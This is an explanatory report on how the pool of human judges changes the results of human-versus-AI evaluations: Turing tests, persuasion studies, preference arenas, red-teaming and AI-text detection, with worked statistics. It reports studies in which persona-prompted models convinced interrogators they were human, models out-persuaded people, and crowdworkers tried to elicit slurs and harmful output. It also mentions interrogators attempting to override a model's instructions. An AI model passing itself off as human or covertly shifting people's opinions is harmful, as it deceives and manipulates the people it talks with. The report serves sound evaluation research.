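# How the choice of human judges shapes results of human-comparison AI evaluations

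## Where people enter a comparison between humans and AI

A human-comparison evaluation uses people's judgments or reactions to determine how an AI system compares with humans or with other systems. Researchers use these tests when no answer key exists. A program can check whether a model has solved an equation, but a person has to read and react to the output to determine whether a chat partner seems human or which of two short stories is better. A judge is anyone whose verdict, vote, rating or change of mind produces the score, and the judge pool is the group from which a study draws its judges.

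Several well-known claims about AI are based on tests of this type, including the claims that chatbots pass the Turing test and that they out-argue champion debaters. Each test used a particular set of people. A result is population-dependent if it changes when the people come from another group.

### Four kinds of test

The oldest kind of comparison between humans and AI is the imitation test, usually called the Turing test after the mathematician Alan Turing, who proposed it in 1950. An interrogator exchanges text messages with witnesses and decides which is human. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) gave each interrogator five minutes with two witnesses at once, a person and a machine. They told one of the machines, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Interrogators picked it as the human in 73% of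 its rounds.

Persuasion studies measure whether people change their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The AI systems shifted participants' ratings 4.6 points more than elite competitive debaters did.

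A preference arena is a public website where users send a request, such as one for a cover letter, to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. The site combines these votes into a ranking of the models. Chatbot Arena is the standard example. Researchers also collect such votes from readers they recruit themselves, sometimes with a human-written text as one of the two options.

Red-teaming means trying to make a model produce harmful or forbidden behaviour in order to find its failures. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 American crowdworkers (people who do short paid tasks through online platforms) tried to get an AI assistant to say something offensive or harmful. Each worker then rated how successful the attempt was from 0 to 4.

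### Who does what

These tests involve human judges and human comparators, the people whose performance the AI has to match or beat. In an imitation test, the interrogator is the judge and the human witness is the comparator, so every data point takes "one machine and two people", as Jones and Bergen put it. In a persuasion study, the human persuader is the comparator and the persuadee is the judge. Researchers measure the persuadee's view before and after the persuasion attempt, but the persuadee never gives a verdict on the AI. Arena voters are also judges, though an arena usually has no human comparator because models wrote both answers.

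In red-teaming, an attacker chooses what to send the model, and a rater of harm decides whether the response counts as a failure. Changing only the rater can change the result considerably. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave several raters the same 520 responses that Llama-3 had produced under attack. One automated classifier counted 1.9% of them as successful attacks, another counted 7.7%, and the study's single human annotator counted 5.0%.

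Sometimes one person holds two of these jobs. In Ganguli and colleagues' study, crowdworkers attacked the model and also graded their own attacks. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) hired 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to compete with AI at imitating famous authors. The same 28 writers served as expert judges, but never judged their own texts. Recruiting from weaker programmes would have changed the standard of both the human writing and the judging.

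Recruiting from a different group often changes both the interrogators and the human witnesses they compare with the model. Jones and Bergen ran their five-minute test once with psychology undergraduates at one Californian university and once with workers from Prolific, a website for finding paid study participants. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, playing the same young person, passed for human in 45% of games with the students and 65% with the Prolific workers. Much of that gap may come from how sharp the interrogators were, but the human witnesses differed too. A student could ask about lunch spots on campus, for example, which works only if the human witness is also a student there. The two groups also differed in average age (21 and 39) and payment (course credit and cash), and the researchers adjusted some background details in the model's instructions to suit each group.

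The choice of people to compare against matters even without human judges, as in an ordinary exam given to both people and AI systems. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, treats experts as often the most informative baseline and asks developers to report how many people they used, their qualifications, and how they were recruited. A model could easily be above human level on the broad baseline and below it on the expert one.

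### Expertise, incentives and susceptibility

Judges differ in more ways than the words "expert" and "layperson" suggest, and it helps to keep three properties apart.

Expertise is knowledge or skill relevant to the judgment being made, so it is narrower than general education. Wan and colleagues noticed that an annotator who programs can tell whether a piece of harmful code would work, but the same annotator may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the evaluator's level of expertise among the things a designer has to consider. But of 13 language-technology papers with user evaluations that *SPHERE* (2025) reviewed, only three had recruited domain experts.

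Incentives are what a judge stands to gain or lose by judging well or quickly. On the platform that supplied most of their attackers, Ganguli and colleagues paid $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, regardless of quality. Some workers therefore settled on a template that made sense for earning money but was a poor way to search for a model's failures. They repeatedly asked for a word that starts with a given letter and insults some group.

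Susceptibility is how much a given text or conversation moves a judge. It is nearly all that matters when the judge is the person being persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 8.7 points among people at the 25th percentile of initial agreement with the policy and 3.7 points among those at the 75th. Part of that gap may exist only because people who already agree have less room to move. The lead also shrank with prior knowledge of the issue, from 7.0 points to 5.4, so expertise and susceptibility can be related even though they are different things.

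The three properties can vary independently. A professor of literature who rates stories for no pay may skim them, and a novice on a large bonus may read every line and still miss what the professor would have caught. In real studies, however, the properties tend to occur together, among human comparators as well as judges. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their lay persuaders £12 an hour and gave them no time to prepare. Their debaters got £30 an hour, three weeks' notice, about eight hours of paid research and the possibility of a £1,000 prize. This combination made sense because the purpose was to give humans their best chance against the AI. The debaters were more persuasive than the lay persuaders (8.3 points against 4.7), but the difference reflects skill, money and preparation together, so it does not show how much expertise contributed by itself.

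### How to read the scores

The simplest score is the win rate, the share of head-to-head comparisons in which the judge picks a given system. Interrogators recruited through Prolific chose LLaMa over the real person in 90 of 139 games, a win rate of 65%. In an imitation test with one human and one machine, random guessing would produce a win rate of 50%.

In tests where a judge sees one text at a time, a raw pass rate mixes skill with habit. A judge who calls every text human lets every machine pass, and has told nothing apart. Sensitivity, written d', removes the habit. Take the share of human texts that the judge calls human (H) and the share of machine texts that the judge calls human (F), convert each to a position on the normal bell curve (z), and subtract:

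d' = z(H) − z(F)

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) used d' to measure how well judges could tell apart two short answers, one by a person and one by GPT-5. A judge who says "human" equally often to human and machine texts has a d' of zero, and one who says it to 84% of human texts and 16% of machine texts has a d' of about 2. People scored 0.77 when asked to pick the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to pick the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on the same pairs, so the texts contained information about their source (encoding) that people did not extract (readout).

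Odds ratios need more care. Odds compare how likely something is to happen with how likely it is not to happen, so a coin with a 50% chance of heads has odds of 1 to 1, an example given in *What's the Risk*. A win rate of 75% means odds of 3 to 1. An odds ratio is one set of odds divided by another, and readers need to know which two. Chakrabarty and colleagues divide the odds that readers choose the AI text by the odds that they choose the human text. With only two options, the second odds are the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the plain odds for the AI text. When ChatGPT had extra training on an author's complete works, the odds ratio for writing quality was 1.87 among expert readers and 5.42 among general readers. These ratios correspond to win rates of 58% and 70%, whereas mistaking 5.42 for plain odds would give 84%.

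Agreement between raters also needs a correction, because two people who toss coins instead of reading will agree on half of all yes-or-no questions. The usual remedy is kappa, which *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* writes in this general form:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures how much raters agree beyond chance, so raters who agree 75% of the time when chance would give 50% have a kappa of 0.5. When Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers re-rate a sample of the attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32 on the five-point scale, and 0.49 after the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. A group can still have a preference when its kappa is low. In the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality (0.08, against 0.41 for the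 experts), but as a group they clearly favoured the AI's prose, even when the AI had not had the extra training.

### One score from several groups

Any pool contains different sorts of judge, and the published score is an average over them. If w stands for a group's share of the judgments and s for the score that group alone would give, then

observed score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …

with the shares adding up to one. This is plain arithmetic and holds for every test described above whose score is an average.

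Suppose skilled judges pick a certain machine as the human 20% of the time, and unskilled judges 50% of the time. If one judge in ten is skilled, the machine's win rate is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 50% = 47%. If six in ten are skilled, the same machine's win rate falls to 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. With 200 judgments, 47% would be statistically indistinguishable from guessing and might well lead to a headline saying the machine passed a Turing test, while 32% would be a clear failure.

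With two groups of judges, the change in the score equals the change in the mix multiplied by the gap between the groups. Here, a 50-point change in the mix times a 30-point gap changes the score by 15 points. If skilled and unskilled judges react alike, the mix makes no difference. Readers can't work out how each group judged from the total alone, because a win rate of 47% could come from this divided pool or from a uniform one in which everybody is nearly guessing.

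Real results also pool different groups of judges. LLaMa's win rate was 45.4% over 108 games with students and 64.7% over 139 games with Prolific workers. Together these give an overall rate of 56%, which describes neither group. Chakrabarty and colleagues showed each pair of texts in their extra-training condition to 21 general readers and three experts, so general readers get 87.5% of the weight when the two groups are pooled to compare results author by author. With win rates of 70% among general readers and 58% among experts, the pooled rate is about 68%, whereas weighting the groups equally would give 64%.

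The shares in the formula are shares of judgments, which can differ a lot from shares of people. In the red-teaming data of Ganguli and colleagues, about 50 of some 300 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. Using the formula to predict the result for a new mix of judges also assumes that each group's own score stays the same. In an imitation test where participants take turns as interrogator and witness, new recruits also change the human witnesses the AI is compared with, so the group scores may shift along with the shares.

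### When more judges help

A score can contain two kinds of error. One is random noise, as when a judge misreads a line or happens to meet a dull witness. This noise averages out as judgments accumulate. If n judgments are independent, the standard error of a win rate p is √(p(1 − p)/n). In the hypothetical pool with 10% skilled judges, 100 judgments give a 95% margin of about 10 points either side of 47%, and 10,000 judgments give a margin of one point.

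But adding judges from the original pool narrows the margin of error around 47%. If 60% of the people who will encounter the machine are skilled, the right figure for them is 32%, and another million judges from that pool would not reduce the 15-point error. The narrower interval would also make the wrong figure look more trustworthy.

A large sample does not correct for bias in who takes part, a problem survey statisticians call the big data paradox. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues) examined a survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week through Facebook. By the end of May 2021, the survey put uptake at 70% when the official count was 53% (Harvard, 2021). AI studies face the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to change the minds of nearly 7,000 people, all of whom had chosen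 to take part in online studies. The researchers note that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently, and recruiting more volunteers would not show whether they do.

Measuring how pools of judges differ requires at least two pools judging the same material. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts had compared the same pairs of model answers. Judges within the same pool often disagreed, and the two experts did so on half of all items. Jha therefore kept only the 2,885 items on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowdworkers and the experts still reached different verdicts on 23.6% of these items, and they named opposite winners on 9.2%. Some of that 9.2% is probably chance, because each pool had only two votes per item, and two pairs of judges from the same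 pool would also sometimes pick opposite winners. Despite these disagreements, experts and crowdworkers ranked the six models in the same order across the whole dataset, and switching pools changed no model's win rate by more than 2.8 points.

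## How interrogators change the result of a Turing test

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with a guessing game. A man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to decide which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before. The result depends on how well interrogators tell men from women in the first game and machines from people in the second. Most modern tests leave out the first game and compare the machine's win rate with 50%.

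Turing also predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that "an average interrogator" would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that this prediction is separate from the test's pass mark, though the figure is often mistaken for it. A machine could fulfil the prediction with a win rate of only 30%. In 2014 the organisers of a contest at the University of Reading used the prediction to announce that a chatbot had passed. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) say in *The Imitation Game According To Turing* that the chatbot's judges may have been more forgiving because it posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy.

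The 1950 article doesn't explain who counts as an average interrogator. Turing said in a 1952 radio discussion that the judge "should not be expert" about machines, as Temtsin and colleagues note. But he let the judge ask anything, and he thought a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance on those terms, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. The first big public contest also used lay judges but restricted their questions.

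### Lay judges who had to play nicely

Early chatbots were very simple. ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the mid-1960s, looks for keywords and returns the user's sentences with the pronouns swapped. Programs of this type were still the main entrants in 1991, when the businessman Hugh Loebner funded a prize for the most human-like program. Shieber, a referee at the competition, described it in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994).

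The organisers recruited judges with no special expertise in computer science through a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond typing ability. They limited each conversation to one topic and forbade judges to use "trickery or guile". Ten judges spent about seven minutes at each of eight terminals, six connected to programs and two to people. They mistook a program for a human in 8 of 60 cases. Five of those errors involved the same program, whose chosen topic was "whimsical conversation", so nonsensical answers could pass as whimsy. Three judges also thought a woman who talked about Shakespeare was a computer, at least one of them because she knew too much.

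After the contest, Shieber asked the winning programmer how he would identify his own program as a computer. The programmer suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, which the rules did not allow. Shieber adds that computer experts could easily tell the programs from the people, so a panel of experts would probably have given the winner a score close to zero. The contest later dropped its limits on questions, and by 1998 half of its judges were experts in AI.

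*Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) objected more generally that Turing's rules leave the judge unspecified, even though success depends on how clever, knowledgeable and insightful the judge is. If a machine passes, either it is intelligent or the judge didn't ask good enough questions, and the result can't show which. Hayes and Ford compared this to an experiment designed to detect nothing, where someone who looked harder might always have found something. They also expected judges' standards to keep changing as people got used to machines. Some Loebner judges had already mistaken a person for a machine because she wrote long, well-formed paragraphs.

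### Two pools, six machines

Before the five-minute test described in the previous section, Jones and Bergen ran tests in which each interrogator talked to a single witness. Temtsin and colleagues report that in one of these, from 2024, interrogators called GPT-4 human 54% of the time, ELIZA 22% and real people 67%. GPT-4 passes if the pass mark is 50%, but interrogators called real people human more often. Comparing each machine's rate with the rate for real people gives a d' of about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 1.2 for ELIZA, so interrogators could still tell GPT-4 from a person, though only slightly better than chance.

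When interrogators talk to a person and a machine side by side, they must choose exactly one as the human, which removes the effect of any general readiness to say "human". Jones and Bergen used this three-party design in a study released as a preprint in 2025 and published in *PNAS* in May 2026. They recruited 126 students and 158 Prolific workers. Each participant played four rounds as interrogator and four as witness and got no feedback along the way. After exclusions, there were 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

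The researchers gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa two sets of instructions. One included the persona of the introverted, slangy young person. The other, plainer set gave some background information and asked the model to convince the interrogator that it was human. The older GPT-4o got the plainer set too. The researchers included ELIZA to check the interrogators' effort, because those who could not spot it were probably not trying.

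| AI witness | Win rate with students (games) | Win rate with Prolific workers (games) | Compared with 50%, students | Compared with 50%, Prolific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% (107) | 76% (147) | above | above |
| LLaMa with persona | 45% (108) | 65% (139) | no clear difference | above |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% (65) | 42% (76) | below | no clear difference |
| LLaMa without persona | 26% (53) | 47% (70) | below | no clear difference |
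| ELIZA | 18% (60) | 27% (73) | below | below |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% (54) | 25% (71) | below | below |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. GPT-4.5 with the persona passes with both students and Prolific workers, and beats the human witnesses in both groups. ELIZA and GPT-4o fail with both. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa fail with students but pass with Prolific workers. LLaMa with the persona passes with both groups, but only the Prolific workers pick it significantly more often than the real person.

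The results split the same way when measured against Turing's forecast that interrogators would be right no more than 70% of the time. Students correctly identified the human in 72% of games against GPT-4.5 without the persona and 74% against LLaMa without it, so both models fell just short of the forecast. Prolific workers did so in 58% and 53% of games, so both models met it comfortably.

Some of these passes depend heavily on small samples. GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games with Prolific workers, which is too few games to rule out a true rate of 50%. The same 42% over about 110 games would have counted as a failure. A changed verdict also doesn't always mean that the pools reliably differ. If each game is treated as independent, the 14-point gap for this model could be due to chance (p is about 0.07). The two LLaMa gaps, of 19 and 21 points, are much harder to attribute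 to chance. All six machines did worse with students than with Prolific workers.

Across all games, students picked the right witness 61% of the time and Prolific workers 47%. *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, UC San Diego's own account of the research, describes the students as performing "slightly better", which understates a gap of 14 percentage points.

The ELIZA check answers part of Hayes and Ford's objection. Both pools of interrogators caught ELIZA far more often than chance, so they were not all guessing. But ELIZA is so crude that catching it is weak evidence that they could have caught a subtler program. ELIZA still won 23% of its games, and inattention was not the only reason. Some interrogators judged it human because it seemed sarcastic or rude, which they did not expect of an AI.

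### Why the gap is more than a difference between judges

The human witnesses in the student pool were also students, so the machine's lower win rate there does not show that students are better interrogators. Students may be easier to recognise as human, perhaps because they write more like the person their interrogator expects. That would lower the machine's win rate even if the interrogators in both pools were equally good.

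GPT-4.5's persona, an introverted 19-year-old, could also matter. It closely matched the student witnesses, so slang would not have helped interrogators tell them apart. The Prolific workers were almost twice as old as the students on average, and some may have written in a tidier, more formal style, which many people associate with AI. Jones and Bergen wonder whether real people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if they had also been told to play the persona.

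The students' shared campus life and the small differences between the models' prompts may also have contributed. ELIZA runs on fixed rules and takes no prompt, so its nine-point gap cannot come from the prompts, but it could come from the interrogators, the witnesses or chance.

Jones and Bergen paired people only within their own pool, so separating these causes would require a crossed design in which students question Prolific workers and Prolific workers question students.

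### What accurate interrogators did

Interrogators made small talk about daily life or work in 61% of games, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half the games. Only 12% of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing imagined in his sample questions about chess and arithmetic.

Questions about the weather and human experiences were among the least effective. Jones and Bergen suggest that models handle such topics well because people have written so much about them. Interrogators did best when they typed something strange or tried to override the model's instructions. These tactics were rare and resemble the trick that the Loebner rules had banned. They may work because they push a model outside ordinary conversation, or skilled interrogators may simply be more likely to use them.

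Prolific workers asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo more often than students, who asked more logic and maths questions. This difference doesn't explain much of the gap in accuracy, since students were more accurate with every type of question except one. Students may have been better at interpreting the answers, but the same pattern would appear if their human witnesses were easier to recognise as human.

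Jones and Bergen asked participants how much they knew about language models and how often they used chatbots, but neither answer consistently predicted accuracy across the two pools. Some other answers predicted accuracy in only one pool. For example, students who thought they had done well usually had, but Prolific workers' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict how well they had done.

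That result is weaker than it may sound because participants rated their own knowledge, and someone can know how a language model works without having practised telling its messages from a person's. The study also didn't set out to recruit specialists. Jones and Bergen leave it to future work to test experts in AI or psychology, cash rewards, and practice with feedback. No such test of current models seems to have followed yet.

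### More time

Five minutes may have been too short for the interrogators, so Jones and Bergen ran a third study with 15-minute games. They recruited 205 Prolific workers, who played 396 games with a median of 44 messages per game. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona.

GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. Both modern models passed again, though GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant. None of the background questions predicted accuracy this time either.

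The extra time may still have helped the interrogators a little. Among Prolific workers, LLaMa's win rate was nine points lower in the fifteen-minute games than in the five-minute games, and ELIZA's was about eleven points lower, although either drop could be due to chance. Students did better in five minutes than the Prolific workers did in fifteen, with LLaMa winning only 45% of its games against them. Changing the pool therefore moved LLaMa's result at least as much as tripling the length of the conversation. The researchers did not repeat the longer test with students, so it is unknown whether the gap between the pools would have lasted.

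Temtsin and colleagues got a very different result with no time limit. They ran both of Turing's games at a New Zealand university, with 37 interrogators in each. In the game with a man and a woman, 16 interrogators identified the players correctly, which is no better than guessing. In the game with GPT-4-Turbo, 36 correctly identified the machine. The interrogators were not experts, and the researchers had even excluded people in the computer science and philosophy departments from the machine game, following Turing's remark about judges.

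The near-perfect score is probably due in large part to how easy the model was to identify. It was older than GPT-4.5, and its instructions told it to answer in formal language, nearly the opposite of the persona that worked so well for Jones and Bergen. In the five-minute games, students had already identified GPT-4o without a persona 83% of the time. The interrogators' preparation and time may also have contributed, since they came to a laboratory, practised with the interface first and took 14 minutes on average. Within the study, longer games were no more accurate than shorter ones, but interrogators made only one mistake in the machine game, so extra time could hardly have improved their accuracy.

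### Interrogators with inside knowledge

If common ground helped the students, a test among people who share a smaller language should be harder for a machine to pass. Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected this when they ran a test in Finnish for *Cultural Competence in Context*. Everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the formal written language, and models are trained on much less Finnish than English. The researchers had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions and told it to match the length of the human answer. Thirty-six people finished the game, each both judging and answering.

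The prediction failed. Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided. There were too few games to rule out a moderate ability to spot the machine, but the results show no sign of one.

The judges gave a reason after each question, and in 23 cases they relied on colloquial Finnish as evidence of a human. Two of those judgments were correct, 15 were wrong and six were undecided. In earlier games, where people imitated members of other social groups, language had been the most reliable clue. The judges in the Turing test knew how Finns talk, but they wrongly assumed that a machine could not talk that way. Questions that tested the known limits of language models worked better, though judges used them in only 14% of cases. Segersven and Henttonen conclude that an interrogator needs realistic expectations of AI as well as inside knowledge.

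The most extreme kind of inside knowledge is knowing the person being simulated. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared two groups of judges who chose among real and simulated replies from one person. The five strangers picked some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, while the seven acquaintances picked the real ones most often.

Wellyanto and colleagues tried something similar in live conversation, using a system that drew on ten years of one author's private messages. Friends and colleagues of the author picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. In another ten rounds, the system competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, and interrogators chose the system seven times. With so few rounds, neither result can be distinguished from guessing. The rules also removed much of the advantage a friend has over a stranger. Players had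 to discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from a skyscraper, because a question like "What did I give you for your birthday last year?" would have ended the game at once.

### Interrogators and readers

A live interrogator chooses the questions, which determine what the witness reveals, and then interprets the answers. Someone who reads a finished transcript only interprets the answers and can't follow up on a suspicious reply.

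In one of the first experiments modelled on Turing's test, the judges read transcripts instead of asking questions. In 1972 Kenneth Colby and colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with real paranoid patients and with PARRY, a program that simulated one. Although the psychiatrists were experts on paranoia, they did no better than chance at telling them apart. Shieber explains that unresponsive answers and abrupt changes of subject are typical of paranoid patients, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. A live interrogator could at least have tried the gibberish test.

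Transcripts are useful for comparing judges because every judge reads the same words. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of conversations from Jones and Bergen's games to test language models as judges. A difference between two judges can't come from better questions or more convincing human witnesses. Human readers could take the same test. If students and Prolific workers read the same mixture of games from both pools, any remaining gap between them would come from the readers alone.

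## Why some judges recognise AI text and others do not

A reader may fail to tell a machine's text from a person's because the text contains no clues to its source, or because the reader overlooks or misinterprets the clues that are there.

The choice of judges matters only if the text contains clues that AI wrote it. Without any, students, crowdworkers and professional editors will all score about 50%. When there are clues, the score depends on who is reading, so a 50% score from one pool is weak evidence of how another pool would do.

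### The same answers read by people and by GPT

Zhao and colleagues took short scenes about lies, irony and misunderstandings from a psychological test called Strange Stories. People and GPT models explained in writing why a character had acted as they did. The researchers kept only correct explanations, so that judges could not identify an author by a mistake, and paired each AI answer with a human one. There were 119 pairs with GPT-4 and 120 with GPT-5. The researchers recruited 3,824 native English speakers through Prolific, and each person judged a single pair. Half had to find the AI's answer and half the person's. Each GPT model also judged the pairs containing answers from its own generation.

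To measure encoding, the researchers described the answers by 12 features, including length, punctuation, typos and repetition. They fitted a logistic regression, which weights and combines the features to estimate which answer a person wrote. Its accuracy was 0.983 on the GPT-4 pairs and 0.925 on the GPT-5 pairs. GPT-4's answers were longer and more repetitive than people's and had fewer typos. GPT-5's answers were not noticeably long, but they had denser punctuation and also had few typos.

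A reader who notices something outside the 12 features could do better than the regression, so the regression's accuracy is not an upper limit. But nobody had told the models to sound human, and a model playing a persona, as in Jones and Bergen's games, might leave fewer clues.

The table shows the sensitivity (d') of people and models on these pairs.

| Judge and pairs | Finding the AI's answer | Finding the person's answer |
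|---|---|---|
| People, GPT-4 pairs | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 pairs | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| People, GPT-5 pairs | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5, GPT-5 pairs | 2.09 | 2.01 |

The percentages these figures correspond to depend on how d' was calculated. When a judge sees both texts, many researchers divide z(H) − z(F) by √2, since the judge has more to go on than with one text. Zhao and colleagues don't divide. If a judge has no preference for the first or second answer, the share of correct choices is then roughly Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the share of a normal bell curve below a given point. On the GPT-5 pairs, people therefore found the AI's answer about 65% of the time and the person's about 55%. If Zhao and colleagues had divided by √2, the same d' values would mean 71% and 58%.

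For GPT-5 as a judge, the same conversion gives about 85%, which is probably too low. The researchers calculated d' separately for each pair, using four judgments in each order, and adjusted perfect scores, which would otherwise make d' infinite. With so few judgments, the adjustment caps d' at about 2.6. GPT-5's average d' of just above 2 is close to that cap and is consistent with an accuracy of around 90%, nearly as high as the regression's.

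Some of the decline in people's sensitivity from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was unavoidable, because the AI and human texts became more alike. The regression's accuracy fell by roughly a third, from a d' of about 4.2 to 2.9. On the same scale, people's sensitivity fell by 43% when they looked for the AI's answer and by 75% when they looked for the person's, so they probably also became worse at using the clues that remained.

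Zhao and colleagues looked for the reason with a second regression, which used the same 12 features to predict what judges chose instead of who wrote the text. Its weights, called readout weights, show which features influenced the judges and in which direction. The researchers compared them with the encoding weights on a scale from −1 (judges read every clue backwards) to 1 (a perfect match). On the GPT-5 pairs, people scored 0.62 when looking for the AI and 0.35 when looking for the person, while GPT-5 scored 0.92 in both tasks. People made little use of punctuation and typos. They still relied on length, which had been a good clue to GPT-4 but did not work for GPT-5.

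GPT-4 made a different mistake as a judge. It also relied on length, the best clue available, but tended to pick the longer answer as the human one. It was right less than a third of the time, which is much worse than guessing and shows that a judge can notice a real difference and draw the wrong conclusion from it.

The wording of the task mattered too. People did about ten points better on the GPT-5 pairs when asked to find the AI answer than when asked to find the human one, even though each pair had one of each, so finding either also identifies the other. Rewording the task can therefore change a study's result considerably, even with the same judges and texts.

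Judges' explanations are a poor substitute for readout weights. GPT-5 named many of the features that predicted its choices but often got their direction wrong. For example, it said that greater detail was a sign of AI, but it was more likely to judge detailed text as human. People's explanations matched their choices better, even though they were less accurate judges than GPT-5.

### Five readers who were almost always right

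Zhao and colleagues tested ordinary readers, whereas Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, looked for readers who were unusually good at recognising AI text. They hired nine freelancers through Upwork and paid them $2 per article for a verdict, a confidence rating and a paragraph of explanation. The 300 articles were English non-fiction of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as *National Geographic* and the *New York Times*, and the other half were AI-generated articles with the same titles and subtitles. The annotators got no training and never learned which articles they had misjudged.

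Five people with varied backgrounds judged whether each of the first 60 articles was written by AI. Half were by GPT-4o. Four of the readers did not use AI, or used it only for things other than writing, and they did little better than chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with backgrounds similar to the fifth reader's, and all of them did about as well on the same articles.

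These five "experts" caught 92.7% of the AI articles on average and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. The four non-experts caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged about 52%. This gives a d' of roughly 3.3 for the experts and 0.1 for the non-experts. However, the non-experts were nearly as confident, with an average self-rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experts.

Experts and non-experts often looked at the same aspects of a text. Non-experts took any fancy word as a sign of AI, while experts knew the particular words that chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts expected people to write more grammatically than AI, but experts knew that people make more mistakes. Non-experts also attributed almost any neutral tone to a machine, which explains many of their false alarms.

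Only the five experts read the other 240 articles. The AI articles among these came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from GPT-4o with paraphrasing, and from OpenAI's o1-Pro, both with and without changes meant to make the text seem human. By majority vote, the experts misjudged one of the 300 articles, labelling an o1-Pro article as human-written.

Individual experts were less reliable than their majority vote. One caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of the plain o1-Pro articles and none of the humanised ones. This expert missed them because they took informality as a sign of human writing. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch as AI-generated.

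Russell and colleagues identified the first expert by performance, which could have been luck, but chose the other four by background and then tested them. All four succeeded, which is good evidence that the background matters. But the true success rate among such people could still be only about 50%, so the study is too small to establish how common this skill is among heavy users of AI. People who use AI for editing and copywriting probably also have more practice in close reading, and nine annotators are too few to separate the effect of that practice from the effect of experience with AI. The researchers present the five experts as an indication of how well untrained people can do at best, and say that claims about a population would need a larger sample.

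### What a majority vote adds

Some of the experts' near-perfect score comes from voting. If five readers each have a probability p of calling a text AI, and their errors are independent, then the probability that at least three of them do so is

p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The formula applies to AI articles, where such a verdict is correct, and to human articles, where it is a false alarm.

| Readers | AI articles caught, one reader | AI articles caught, majority of five | False alarms, one reader | False alarms, majority of five |
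|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 92.7% | 99.7% | 3.3% | under 0.1% |
| Non-experts | 56.7% | 62% | 52% | 54% |

Voting removes most of the experts' mistakes, since three of them rarely misjudge the same article. Among non-experts, it mostly strengthens their tendency to label articles as AI. A panel of 101 non-experts would catch about 91% of AI articles but would also flag about 66% of the human ones.

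A researcher could require more than a simple majority of the panel before labelling an article AI-written. If non-experts really flag AI articles five percentage points more often than human ones, a cut-off between the two rates would separate them with enough readers, but being right 95% of the time would take more than a thousand independent readers per article. The five-point difference also comes from just 120 judgments of AI articles and 120 of human ones, so it may well be chance, in which case adding readers wouldn't help.

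Real readers' errors are also not fully independent. The experts made their one joint mistake because the three who focused most on vocabulary and sentence structure found too few of those clues. Non-experts who all distrust fancy words will misjudge the same articles, so adding more of them would help less than the formula suggests.

### A larger test, with older machines

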